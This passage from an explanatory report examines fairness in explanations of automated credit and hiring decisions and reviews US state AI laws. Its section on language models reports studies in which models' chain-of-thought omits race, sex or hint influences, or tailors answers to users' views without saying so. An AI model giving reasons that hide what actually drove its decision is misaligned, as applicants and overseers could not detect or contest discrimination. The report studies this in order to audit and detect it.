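They then measured faithfulness on records of incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. The gaps were largest when they used LIME, which fits a separate simple model around each person, to explain a neural network. Among the law students, faithfulness for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. In the income data, faithfulness differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but for the defendants, the worst-served group was less than a point below average. The worst-served group was not always a minority, and gaps remained when the researchers trained the complex model on equal numbers from each group. A shortage of data about minorities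 therefore can't be the whole cause.

SHAP showed no gap when the explanation used every input, because its shares then reproduce the model's score. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited the number of inputs. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a different test and found instead that SHAP was among the methods most prone to differences between groups. They made small random changes to every input except the five that an explanation ranked highest, then measured how far the prediction moved. A large movement meant that the explanation had missed something important. This test is closer to what a refused applicant experiences, since a notice names only a few factors.

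On that test, groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 combinations of method, model and dataset, and seven of those involved neural networks. Dai and colleagues also checked whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeating the calculation gave the same answer, and how many inputs each explanation included. Across all their tests, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance. They warn against forcing explanations to be equally short for every group. If a model really uses more facts about one group, shorter explanations for people in that group would be less faithful to the model.

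Remedies have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME's simple models with extra weight on the cases those models had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets without significantly reducing overall faithfulness, but a gap of 1 to 2 points remained in the income data. For decision-tree explanations, they repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This mostly didn't help, and in one case it widened the gap.

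They also tried making the complex model itself fairer. On the law students' records, the gap in how often a decision tree agreed with the model fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well the tree reproduced the model's ranking of students rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When they pushed the model almost to equal pass rates, it was of little use because it predicted success for over 99% of students.

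More recent work has changed how engineers train the model. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, used 20,148 social media posts in which people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They compared these with the words that explanation methods identified as the basis for a classifier's decision, and the two sets matched better for posts about some groups than others. They then trained a classifier both to find the marked words and to discard information about which group a post targeted. This substantially reduced the largest gap between groups, and the classifier was also more accurate than two ordinary ones. Discarding group information more aggressively narrowed the gap further but reduced accuracy somewhat.

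This remedy makes explanations look equally sensible to people, but it doesn't necessarily make them equally faithful to how the classifier works. If a classifier called a post hateful because it named a group, an explanation that highlighted an insult instead would match human judgement better but describe the classifier less accurately.

### Who gets the interpretable model

A hybrid system may decide some cases with a short list of rules and leave the rest to a complex model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* gives an example that predicts reoffending. Its three rules cover people aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes, people aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes, and people aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest decides every other case, so nobody under 24 can get a decision they could check by hand.

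The study defines a group's coverage as the share of its members whose cases the rules decide, and measures inequality as the highest group coverage minus the lowest. If our lender's rules decided 420 of the 600 applications from group A and 160 of the 400 from group B, coverage would be 70% and 40%, and inequality would be 30 percentage points.

The researchers used four existing methods to build thousands of hybrids from the COMPAS and Adult data and a large American employment survey, then compared those of nearly equal accuracy. In some, the rules decided almost every case in one age, sex or racial group and almost none in another, a difference of close to 100 percentage points. The differences were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of all people. In the COMPAS data, the rules produced by one method generally covered a smaller share of African-American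 defendants than of other defendants. Chance also played a part, since some people fell under the rules in about half of the equally accurate hybrids and under the complex model in the rest.

To reduce these gaps, the researchers changed two of the methods to reject any list of rules whose coverage differed by more than 5 points between groups in the training data. Coverage differences also fell sharply for people outside the training data, while accuracy barely changed and the lists grew only slightly longer. In many cases the hybrids' decisions became more equal too. But the limit did not reduce the element of chance for individuals, and a lender that imposed it would have to use applicants' groups in training, which is legally uncertain in the United States.

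Equal coverage is also a modest goal, because coverage does not depend on what the rules decide. If the rules refuse most of a group's members, the group still has high coverage. Those members know why they were turned down, but they might prefer a complex model that approved more of them.

### Explanations written by language models

Most applicants can't do much with a list of Shapley shares, so some organisations use a large language model to turn the list into a letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether such letters serve all groups equally well. They trained models on records of German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students, then selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset. Five language models wrote each person a letter based on the three inputs with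 the largest shares and the person's other details.

To find the causes of any differences, the researchers generated the letters in three ways. They disclosed the person's protected characteristics to the language model, withheld them, or replaced one of them with a false value. The table shows three of the differences they found.

| Language model | People | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
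| GPT-4o mini | Saudi employees | Letter correctly says whether the main input helped or hurt | 37% of women, 70% of men |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Law school applicants | Letter says protected characteristics played no part | 38% of non-white applicants, 12% of white applicants |
| GPT-4.1 | School students | Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.37 for boys, 0.44 for girls |

GPT-4o mini's errors came from its assumptions about work. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. The language model wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because longer experience sounds better. More women than men had one to five years, so more women got a false explanation. Younger employees had the same problem, and presenting them as older didn't make their letters more accurate. This resembles indirect discrimination, because the language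 model made the same mistake about anyone with that much experience.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclaimers, which assured applicants that race played no part, are closer to direct discrimination. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the share of letters with a disclaimer fell from 38% to 10%. The letters were limited to 250 words, so a disclaimer left less room for explanation. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of their less important details when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it wasn't.

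The tone of GPT-4.1's letters also changed with the gender label, falling from 0.44 to 0.36 when girls were labeled as boys. The score is based on counts of positive and negative words, so it is unclear whether a student would notice the difference.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that no single remedy was enough. The two most expensive language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made so few factual errors that their accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, but content and tone still did. Withholding protected characteristics removed most of those differences, but it left the cheaper models' factual errors in place and made one kind worse. GPT-4o mini sometimes told employees who had outside job offers that they had few. It made this error in 20 of 38 cases when it wasn't given those characteristics, and in 6 when it was.

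Only the two expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the characteristics were withheld from them. That combination costs more and makes the letters less personal. It also requires the lender to send applicants' details to an outside company. A lender could avoid this by running a small model itself, but more of the explanations would be false. With 100 people per dataset, the study could also have missed smaller differences. Newer language models will probably make fewer factual errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still added its disclaimers despite being more accurate.

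*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports much more widespread differences, but on weaker evidence. Five language models explained identical decisions about people whose names suggested different groups, and the explanations differed on all eight measures, including length and tone. The main test counted any difference in either direction as a disparity. Two explanations written for people from the same group would also differ in length, so the test can't separate bias from ordinary variation. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, reduced one measure of difference by 78% to 95% but had no significant effect on style.

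Neither study asked people from different groups what they understood. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, no existing measure shows whether all groups are equally able to understand and act on the explanations they get.

### Advice that costs one group more to follow

Suppose the lender truthfully tells refused applicants how much debt to pay off before applying again. The typical applicant in group A has to pay off £1,500 and can spare £300 a month, so she qualifies in five months. The typical applicant in group B has to pay off £2,000 and can spare £100 a month, which takes her 20 months.

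Researchers usually measure how difficult it is to act on an explanation by the size of the smallest change that would get the applicant approved, and compare the averages for each group. By that measure, the change group B needs is only a third larger (£2,000 against £1,500), although its members need four times as long to make it. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* notes that earlier studies found differences in difficulty between groups even where a model predicted about equally well for each, and that researchers have begun to develop methods for reducing these differences.

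Publishing the criteria can add to the disadvantage, because people can also raise their scores in ways that don't make them more likely to repay. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that even creditworthy Americans open new lines of credit just to improve their scores. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied what happens when this is harder for one group than another. In their model, an institution publishes its rule, knowing that people will adapt to it, and everyone who can gain by adapting does so.

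For example, a lender might want to approve people whose scores would be at least 620 if they did nothing to raise them. A loan is worth enough to applicants that those in group A will raise their scores by up to 30 points to get one. Each point costs applicants in group B three times as much, so they will raise theirs by at most 10.

| Published cut-off | Lowest original score approved in group A | Lowest original score approved in group B |
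|---|---|---|
| 620 | 590 | 610 |
| 630 | 600 | 620 |
| 640 | 610 | 630 |
| 650 | 620 | 640 |

At a cut-off of 640, the lender approves people in group A with original scores of 610 to 619, who are poor risks, and rejects people in group B with original scores of 620 to 629, who are good risks. No single cut-off avoids both mistakes. The lender could get every decision right by publishing a cut-off of 650 for group A and 630 for group B, but that would be direct discrimination. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that the institution's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the group that can raise its scores more easily and wrongly rejects some members of the other group.

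One possible remedy is a subsidy that makes adapting cheaper for the disadvantaged group. This can reduce the institution's mistakes, but the institution also changes its rule in response. In some cases, the institution benefits while both groups end up worse off.

Milli and colleagues count the cost to people who deserve approval:

social burden = average, over people who would repay, of the lowest cost of getting approved

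With a cut-off of 640, someone with an original score of 620 has to gain 20 points. For an applicant in group A, that costs two-thirds of what the loan is worth to her. For an applicant in group B, it costs twice what the loan is worth, so she gives up. With a cut-off of 620, neither would have to do anything. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that starts from the cut-off it would use if nobody adapted can become more accurate only by increasing this burden. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the difference grows as the institution protects itself better against adaptation. They suggest a cut-off between the two extremes, which reduces the burden but lets in more people who have merely improved their scores.

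Both theories assume that adapting changes the score without changing how likely the person is to repay. That fits opening an unnecessary credit card, but paying off £2,000 of debt does make someone a safer borrower. A lender can therefore publish its criteria with less risk if those criteria reward changes like paying off debt, although the applicant in group B will still need 20 months to make them.

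## Do language models state the real reasons for their decisions?

A large language model can both make a decision and write the letter explaining it. For example, an employer might give it a CV and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant. An ordinary credit model scores a fixed list of inputs, which an auditor can check one at a time. A language model has no such list, and anything in the CV can affect its answer, including the applicant's name, college, hobbies and punctuation. If the employer asks for reasons, the model will give fluent ones about her skills and experience. In experiments, such reasons help people predict what a model will do, but they regularly leave out the effects of sex and race.

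Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a loan application, the model might write that the applicant's debts are low for her income, but that her credit score is poor enough that the lender should refuse. This text resembles the explanation the law requires, because it is in plain language, concerns one applicant and leads from the facts to a conclusion she can dispute. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring with anonymised CVs, describes such rationales as an accessible form of explanation but warns that they can rationalise a biased decision without exposing its cause.

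This can happen because a language model produces both its reasoning and its decision by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given all the text so far. The name at the top of a CV can therefore affect which strengths and weaknesses the reasoning stresses, even when the reasoning is coherent and never mentions the name.

### How to test for an unstated influence

Researchers test language models much as Agan and Starr tested employers, with paired applications. Suppose the invented lender lets a language model judge its 1,000 applications. An auditor would then:

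1. Write two versions of each application that differ only in one trait, such as a man's or a woman's name.
2. Give the model each version separately, and record its decision and its reasoning.
3. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ, and check whether they favour one version more often than chance would explain.
4. Read the reasoning in those pairs and count how often it gives the trait as a reason.

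Suppose the model approves only the woman's version in 60 pairs and only the man's in 30. Women's approval rate is then 3 points higher. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired decisions, gives

(|60 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 9.3

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance alone less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can conclude that sex affects the decisions. If the reasoning cites sex in only 9 of the 90 pairs, the influence is mostly unstated.

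The test shows an influence on the decisions as a whole, but it can't show whether that influence changed the decision on a particular applicant. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's choice of words, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. Some of the 90 pairs would have differed even if the auditor had changed nothing. The explanations can also vary between runs, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

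Earlier researchers mostly planted hints in exam questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of models' explanations varied greatly with the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust these explanations.

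### Traits that changed decisions but not the stated reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that matter in real decisions. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model acted as a recruiter with 1,336 CVs for a technology job, a loan officer with 2,500 invented applications, and a university admissions officer with 1,500 invented applications.

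For each task, the researchers showed another language model 30 sample applications and asked it which traits might sway a biased person. A further model wrote the paired versions, and a checking model discarded traits whose versions also differed in other ways. That left 90 traits for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions. Testing 152 traits at the usual 5% level would produce about eight false alarms, so the researchers required stronger evidence the more traits they tested. They counted an influence as unstated if the reasoning cited the trait in no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

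The table shows how many percentage points the favoured trait added to the approval rate, and in how many of the seven models. A dash means no unstated effect was found.

| Favoured trait | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 1.5–2.8 (5 models) | 2.6–6.0 (3 models) |
| Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority | 2.7–5.1 (5 models) | 2.0–6.0 (2 models) | 2.6–5.8 (4 models) |
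| Belonging to a minority religion | – | 3.7 (1 model) | – |
| Speaking Spanish | 4.0 (1 model) | – | – |
| Writing good English | – | 2.1–4.8 (3 models) | – |
| Writing formally | – | 3.3–4.4 (2 models) | – |

In one pair, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called his income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. Across all the pairs where the decision changed with the ethnicity, the reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time. If the man received a refusal letter based on the rejection's reasoning, he would learn that his income looked inconsistent with his job and could send in his payslips, but he would not learn that the model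 had accepted the same income from an African American applicant.

Writing style had a similar effect. Gemma 3 27B treated a holiday as a serious warning sign when the loan request was written casually, and as a minor concern when it was written formally.

A model may state an influence in one task and omit it in another. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points, but the researchers did not count it as an unstated influence because the reasoning mentioned it in 79% of responses. In loan decisions, the effect was much smaller and the reasoning rarely mentioned it. An employer may have a good reason to want fluent English, but a lender has less reason to care, and poor English can be a proxy for national origin.

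The models may also have responded partly to ethnicity or culture, using Spanish as a proxy. The researchers added fluent French, German, Mandarin or Spanish to 200 CVs and tested them on four models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had almost no effect. However, none of these differences passed the study's strictest test.

Grok 4.1 Fast illustrates why a model with few unstated biases may still be unfair. For one race-related trait, race came up in 67.5% of its reasoning on ordinary applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes the reasoning included an applicant's heritage only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these dismissals as mentions, so a model could favour one group without the bias being listed as unstated, even if its reasoning dismissed the trait every time.

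When the researchers tested the method on a model with biases they had planted, it found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide and correctly set aside all 40 they had told it to state. However, it can only find traits that the first language model suggests, and the rewritten applications may differ in unintended ways. About a third of the confidence intervals include zero, but the researchers treated the two versions as unrelated samples when calculating them, which probably overstates the uncertainty. The invented applications also contain odd combinations of details, such as the janitor's income, that leave a model unusually free to interpret the facts either way.

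### Bias that returned with realistic job details

The CVs came from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, an earlier hiring study by Karvonen and Marks (2025). They gave models CVs with names typical of Black or white men or women, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates close to zero.

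Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points under the same instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking these models to reason first removed the gaps, but they came back when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates.

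Across the experiments, the models consistently favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points. The researchers suspected that the company descriptions were the cause, since Meta's page included a phrase about wanting people from all backgrounds, but removing every such phrase made little difference.

The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also closely examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed, and again found none. They suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, which a model cannot solve without working through the steps. Screening a CV is easier, and a model can produce a plausible justification for either answer.

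Removing names would not solve the problem. When the researchers took out the names and added membership of a college alumni network, models favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

### Editing race and sex inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, a combination of numbers that tracks race. They found a direction for sex the same way.

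They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups:

edited numbers = original numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If texts about white people average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 10, the edit sets the value to 7 for everyone. The edit applies to every piece of text in every layer, without a label giving the applicant's race.

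The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on the college test, although the researchers had found the directions from texts that stated race openly or implied it through names. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit makes decisions fairer but not easier to explain. The model's stated reasoning did not mention race even before the edit, so an applicant can't tell from it whether the employer has made the edit or whether it worked. An engineer can state exactly how the edit changes the model's numbers, but those numbers have no everyday meaning, whereas Cerrato and colleagues' corrections took the form of a changed input, such as three years in a job instead of two. The race direction may also carry other information, such as information about a college's courses, and the edit would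 remove some of that too.

An employer could find part of the reason for a decision by running the application several times with the edit and several times without it. If the results differed consistently, information linked to race or sex probably influenced the decision. But the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

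Inspecting those numbers also reveals less than one might hope. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. They gave it three tools that translate a model's internal numbers into descriptions, but none made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. One tool's descriptions usually included both the changed detail and the behaviour, but they identified the detail as the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Most of the conversations were ordinary chatbot exchanges, so the tools might work better on hiring decisions.

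### What tests of 2026 models show

Newer models have less consistent biases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, but no later model did so significantly. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex, while GLM-5.1 favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points and Qwen3.5 by 1.0. The models could answer only yes or no, so the study has no data on their stated reasons.

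*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores and none in the scores from MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. For example, Nemotron gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. According to the study, finding no difference does not prove that a model is neutral.

A badly designed test can also create a difference. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that a standard method, which forces a model to choose between two CVs, produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 because of format and position, not real bias. An employer that applied the four-fifths rule to that figure would think its system was failing badly. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided position effects by having models judge each application separately.

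The tendency to favour women and Black applicants seems to come from the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and human norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after this stage and found that this stage made both advantages about five times as large and more than doubled a penalty for disabled applicants. After this training, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the published training data of the model Olmo 3, material that advocates equality was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

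The best evidence on whether 2026 models disclose what influenced them comes from a test about users' opinions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, questions such as how to vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received signs of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool returned.

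When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the views than when they were told them, and less often when the information came from a tool than from the user's message. The difference between tool and message ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models to name their sources narrowed this gap in unstated tailoring for seven models but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the model disclosed tailoring less often when the information came from the user's message. Warning models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

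In hiring software, too, a model can often infer an applicant's race or sex from a retrieved document. If the pattern holds for applicants' traits as well as users' opinions, the model's stated reasoning will be least complete where an employer most needs to check it for discrimination.

### The case for stated reasons

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a text that omits an influence may be incomplete without being false, since no short account can include everything that affected an answer. They repeated the exam-hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to these texts, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the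 hint test passed another test.

They also generated many texts for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Generating more texts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was a mark beside the answer or a line of hidden data.

This is a fair objection to calling every omission a falsehood, but it is little help to a refused applicant. She gets one text, not 16, and American lenders must name every principal reason for a refusal. If her race was one of those reasons, an explanation that omits it is inadequate, even if the rest is accurate.

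Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide stronger evidence that stated reasons are useful. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make predictions about patients, employees and other people and to explain them. Other language models then had to guess what each model would predict about a similar person, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of wrong guesses that the explanation put right:

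gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

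Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five guessing models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In an income-prediction task, however, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures reflect difficulty describing complicated reasoning, not an attempt to hide social bias.

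Their results are compatible with the hiring and loan experiments. If race changes three decisions in 100, an explanation that leaves it out can still support correct predictions of the other 97. An employer can therefore use a model's stated reasons to learn roughly which traits improve an applicant's chances, but needs paired tests to find a 3-point gap.

Paired tests can also help with a single refusal if the employer repeats them. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times and compared how often the behaviour occurred, to separate a real influence from chance. Investigating one behaviour fully took 5 to 15 such comparisons and cost $1 to $2. An employer could run the same comparison on a refused applicant's CV, changing only her name, and give her the interview rate for each name along with the model's reasons. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict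 which changes would alter their own answers, and the models improved even on kinds of question that the training had not included.

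## How do recent laws rank the two requirements?

Paired tests can show employers and lenders, at little expense, whether race or sex changes their models' decisions. In 2026, American law moved away from requiring them to check. Colorado repealed a pioneering state act that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI, and the federal credit regulator removed indirect discrimination from its rules. Both still require companies to tell people about decisions made about them. The European Union kept its transparency and non-discrimination requirements but gave companies more time to meet them.

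### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado passed its first AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. The act would have required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful indirect discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

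The new act covers much the same decisions as the earlier law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists what the legislature removed.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
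| Tell people that a system is used | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and how the system contributed | The decision, and the system's role in it |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

Suppose the invented lender does business in Colorado. The 2024 act would have required it to assess its model every year, and an honest assessment would have found the approval rates of 60% and 42%. Under the 2026 act, it must post a notice that it uses a model and send a disclosure within 30 days to each of the 472 people it refuses, and it can do both without comparing the groups.

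The transparency requirement shrank too, though by less. The 2024 act entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new statute requires a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. Our lender still has to give reasons because federal credit law requires them, and the new statute lets it put the reasons and the description in one notice. An employer has no such federal duty. It might satisfy the statute by telling an applicant that it rejected her and that a scoring system had ranked her too low for an interview.

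She could then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data about her. She could also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but the act doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to that information. The employer may withhold trade secrets from her if it tells her it is doing so.

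### Which discrimination law still applies in Colorado

The act leaves ordinary discrimination law in force. A company can still be liable under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and other state discrimination laws, for a decision that an automated system materially influenced. Neither using such a system nor sending every required notice is a defence.

The act also requires courts to divide fault between the company that builds a system and the company that uses it. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or configured it to be used, so the developer of a marketing model would not be liable if a lender repurposed it to refuse loans. Contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party are void. For example, a software supplier can't require employers that buy its hiring tool to cover damages caused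 by the supplier's own conduct.

These are gains for accountability, but they help only someone who can bring a discrimination claim. Companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied with the act, but the act doesn't require testing for discrimination, so the records need not include any test results. The 2024 act would have required companies to look for evidence of discrimination, whereas under the new act someone must first suspect discrimination and then obtain the data.

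Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that critics of the 2024 act called its requirements unworkable, feared they would stifle innovation, and thought they fell too heavily on smaller companies. The federal government also opposed the act. The replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

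The 2024 act already excused many AI users with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments, which weakens the complaint about small companies. The new act has no general exemption by size. A better argument against the 2024 act is that it mainly added paperwork, because discrimination was already illegal. But that paperwork included the comparison between groups, the only part of the process that would have revealed our lender's gap.

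EPIC objects to the lost safeguards and to the number of industries the new act exempts. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado law are treated as compliant in their insurance business, and the act largely exempts many health-care organisations except when they hire. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals can't sue under it. Levi and Ghaemmaghami put the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, most companies get 60 days to fix a problem before enforcement.

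### The attorney general's rules

Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The first draft is dated 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. An interim draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

The act's duties apply only when a system "materially influences" a decision, so the interim draft has to settle when that happens. Suppose our lender's model recommends a refusal, and a loan officer reads the recommendation and refuses. She may have followed the model or reached the same view herself. The draft presumes that the model materially influenced her decision, because its output concerned the applicant, she reviewed it, and her decision matched it. The lender can rebut the presumption, for example by showing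 that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation, because a good reviewer and a good model will often agree. They will, but people also tend to follow a computer's advice, and only the lender knows what its officer did. A presumption that the lender can rebut seems a fair way to deal with a fact the applicant can't check.

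The Chamber also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility cut-offs. That would risk exempting hand-built scorecards like Earnest's.

Other parts of the draft would give applicants more than the statute's wording does. A company would have to name the sources of its data, including particular data brokers, courts or former employers. Someone who asked for her personal data would also receive her final score or rank, though she would have no right to have the score corrected. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, and that tracing every source may be impossible for companies with many suppliers. The Chamber would rather companies disclose categories of sources. An applicant told only that the data came from "public records" would struggle to find the court file with the mistake, so naming the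 source would help her more than almost anything else on the list.

Other critics think the draft is too lenient. EPIC and two other advocacy groups said in October that it contained provisions that companies could use to evade their responsibilities.

### A law in force that nobody can enforce yet

The start date is still 1 January 2027, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported on 20 November. Business groups asked for more time, and the Chamber proposed at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the office.

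In April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued to block the 2024 act. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that on 27 April a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the act or any replacement passed in the same session. The order covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI can make until 28 days after the final rules.

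If the rules became final on 18 December, xAI could file as late as 15 January. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could never pursue violations from on or before 15 March. Because only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies would be legally required to send notices from 1 January but would face no penalty for failing to send them during the first ten weeks. As of mid-November, the case was still on hold and the court had not ruled on any of xAI's claims.

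California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and rank the requirements differently. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement, so a lender whose officers properly review each case is not covered. Where the rules do apply, people can ask how the system processed their information, and a business must generally let them either opt out or appeal to a human. A business need not offer either option if the system solely assesses someone's ability for a job or a place on a course, and does so "without unlawfully discriminating". An employer that wants to use this exception therefore has a reason to test its system for discrimination, which Colorado's new act does not give it.

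### The same choice in American credit law

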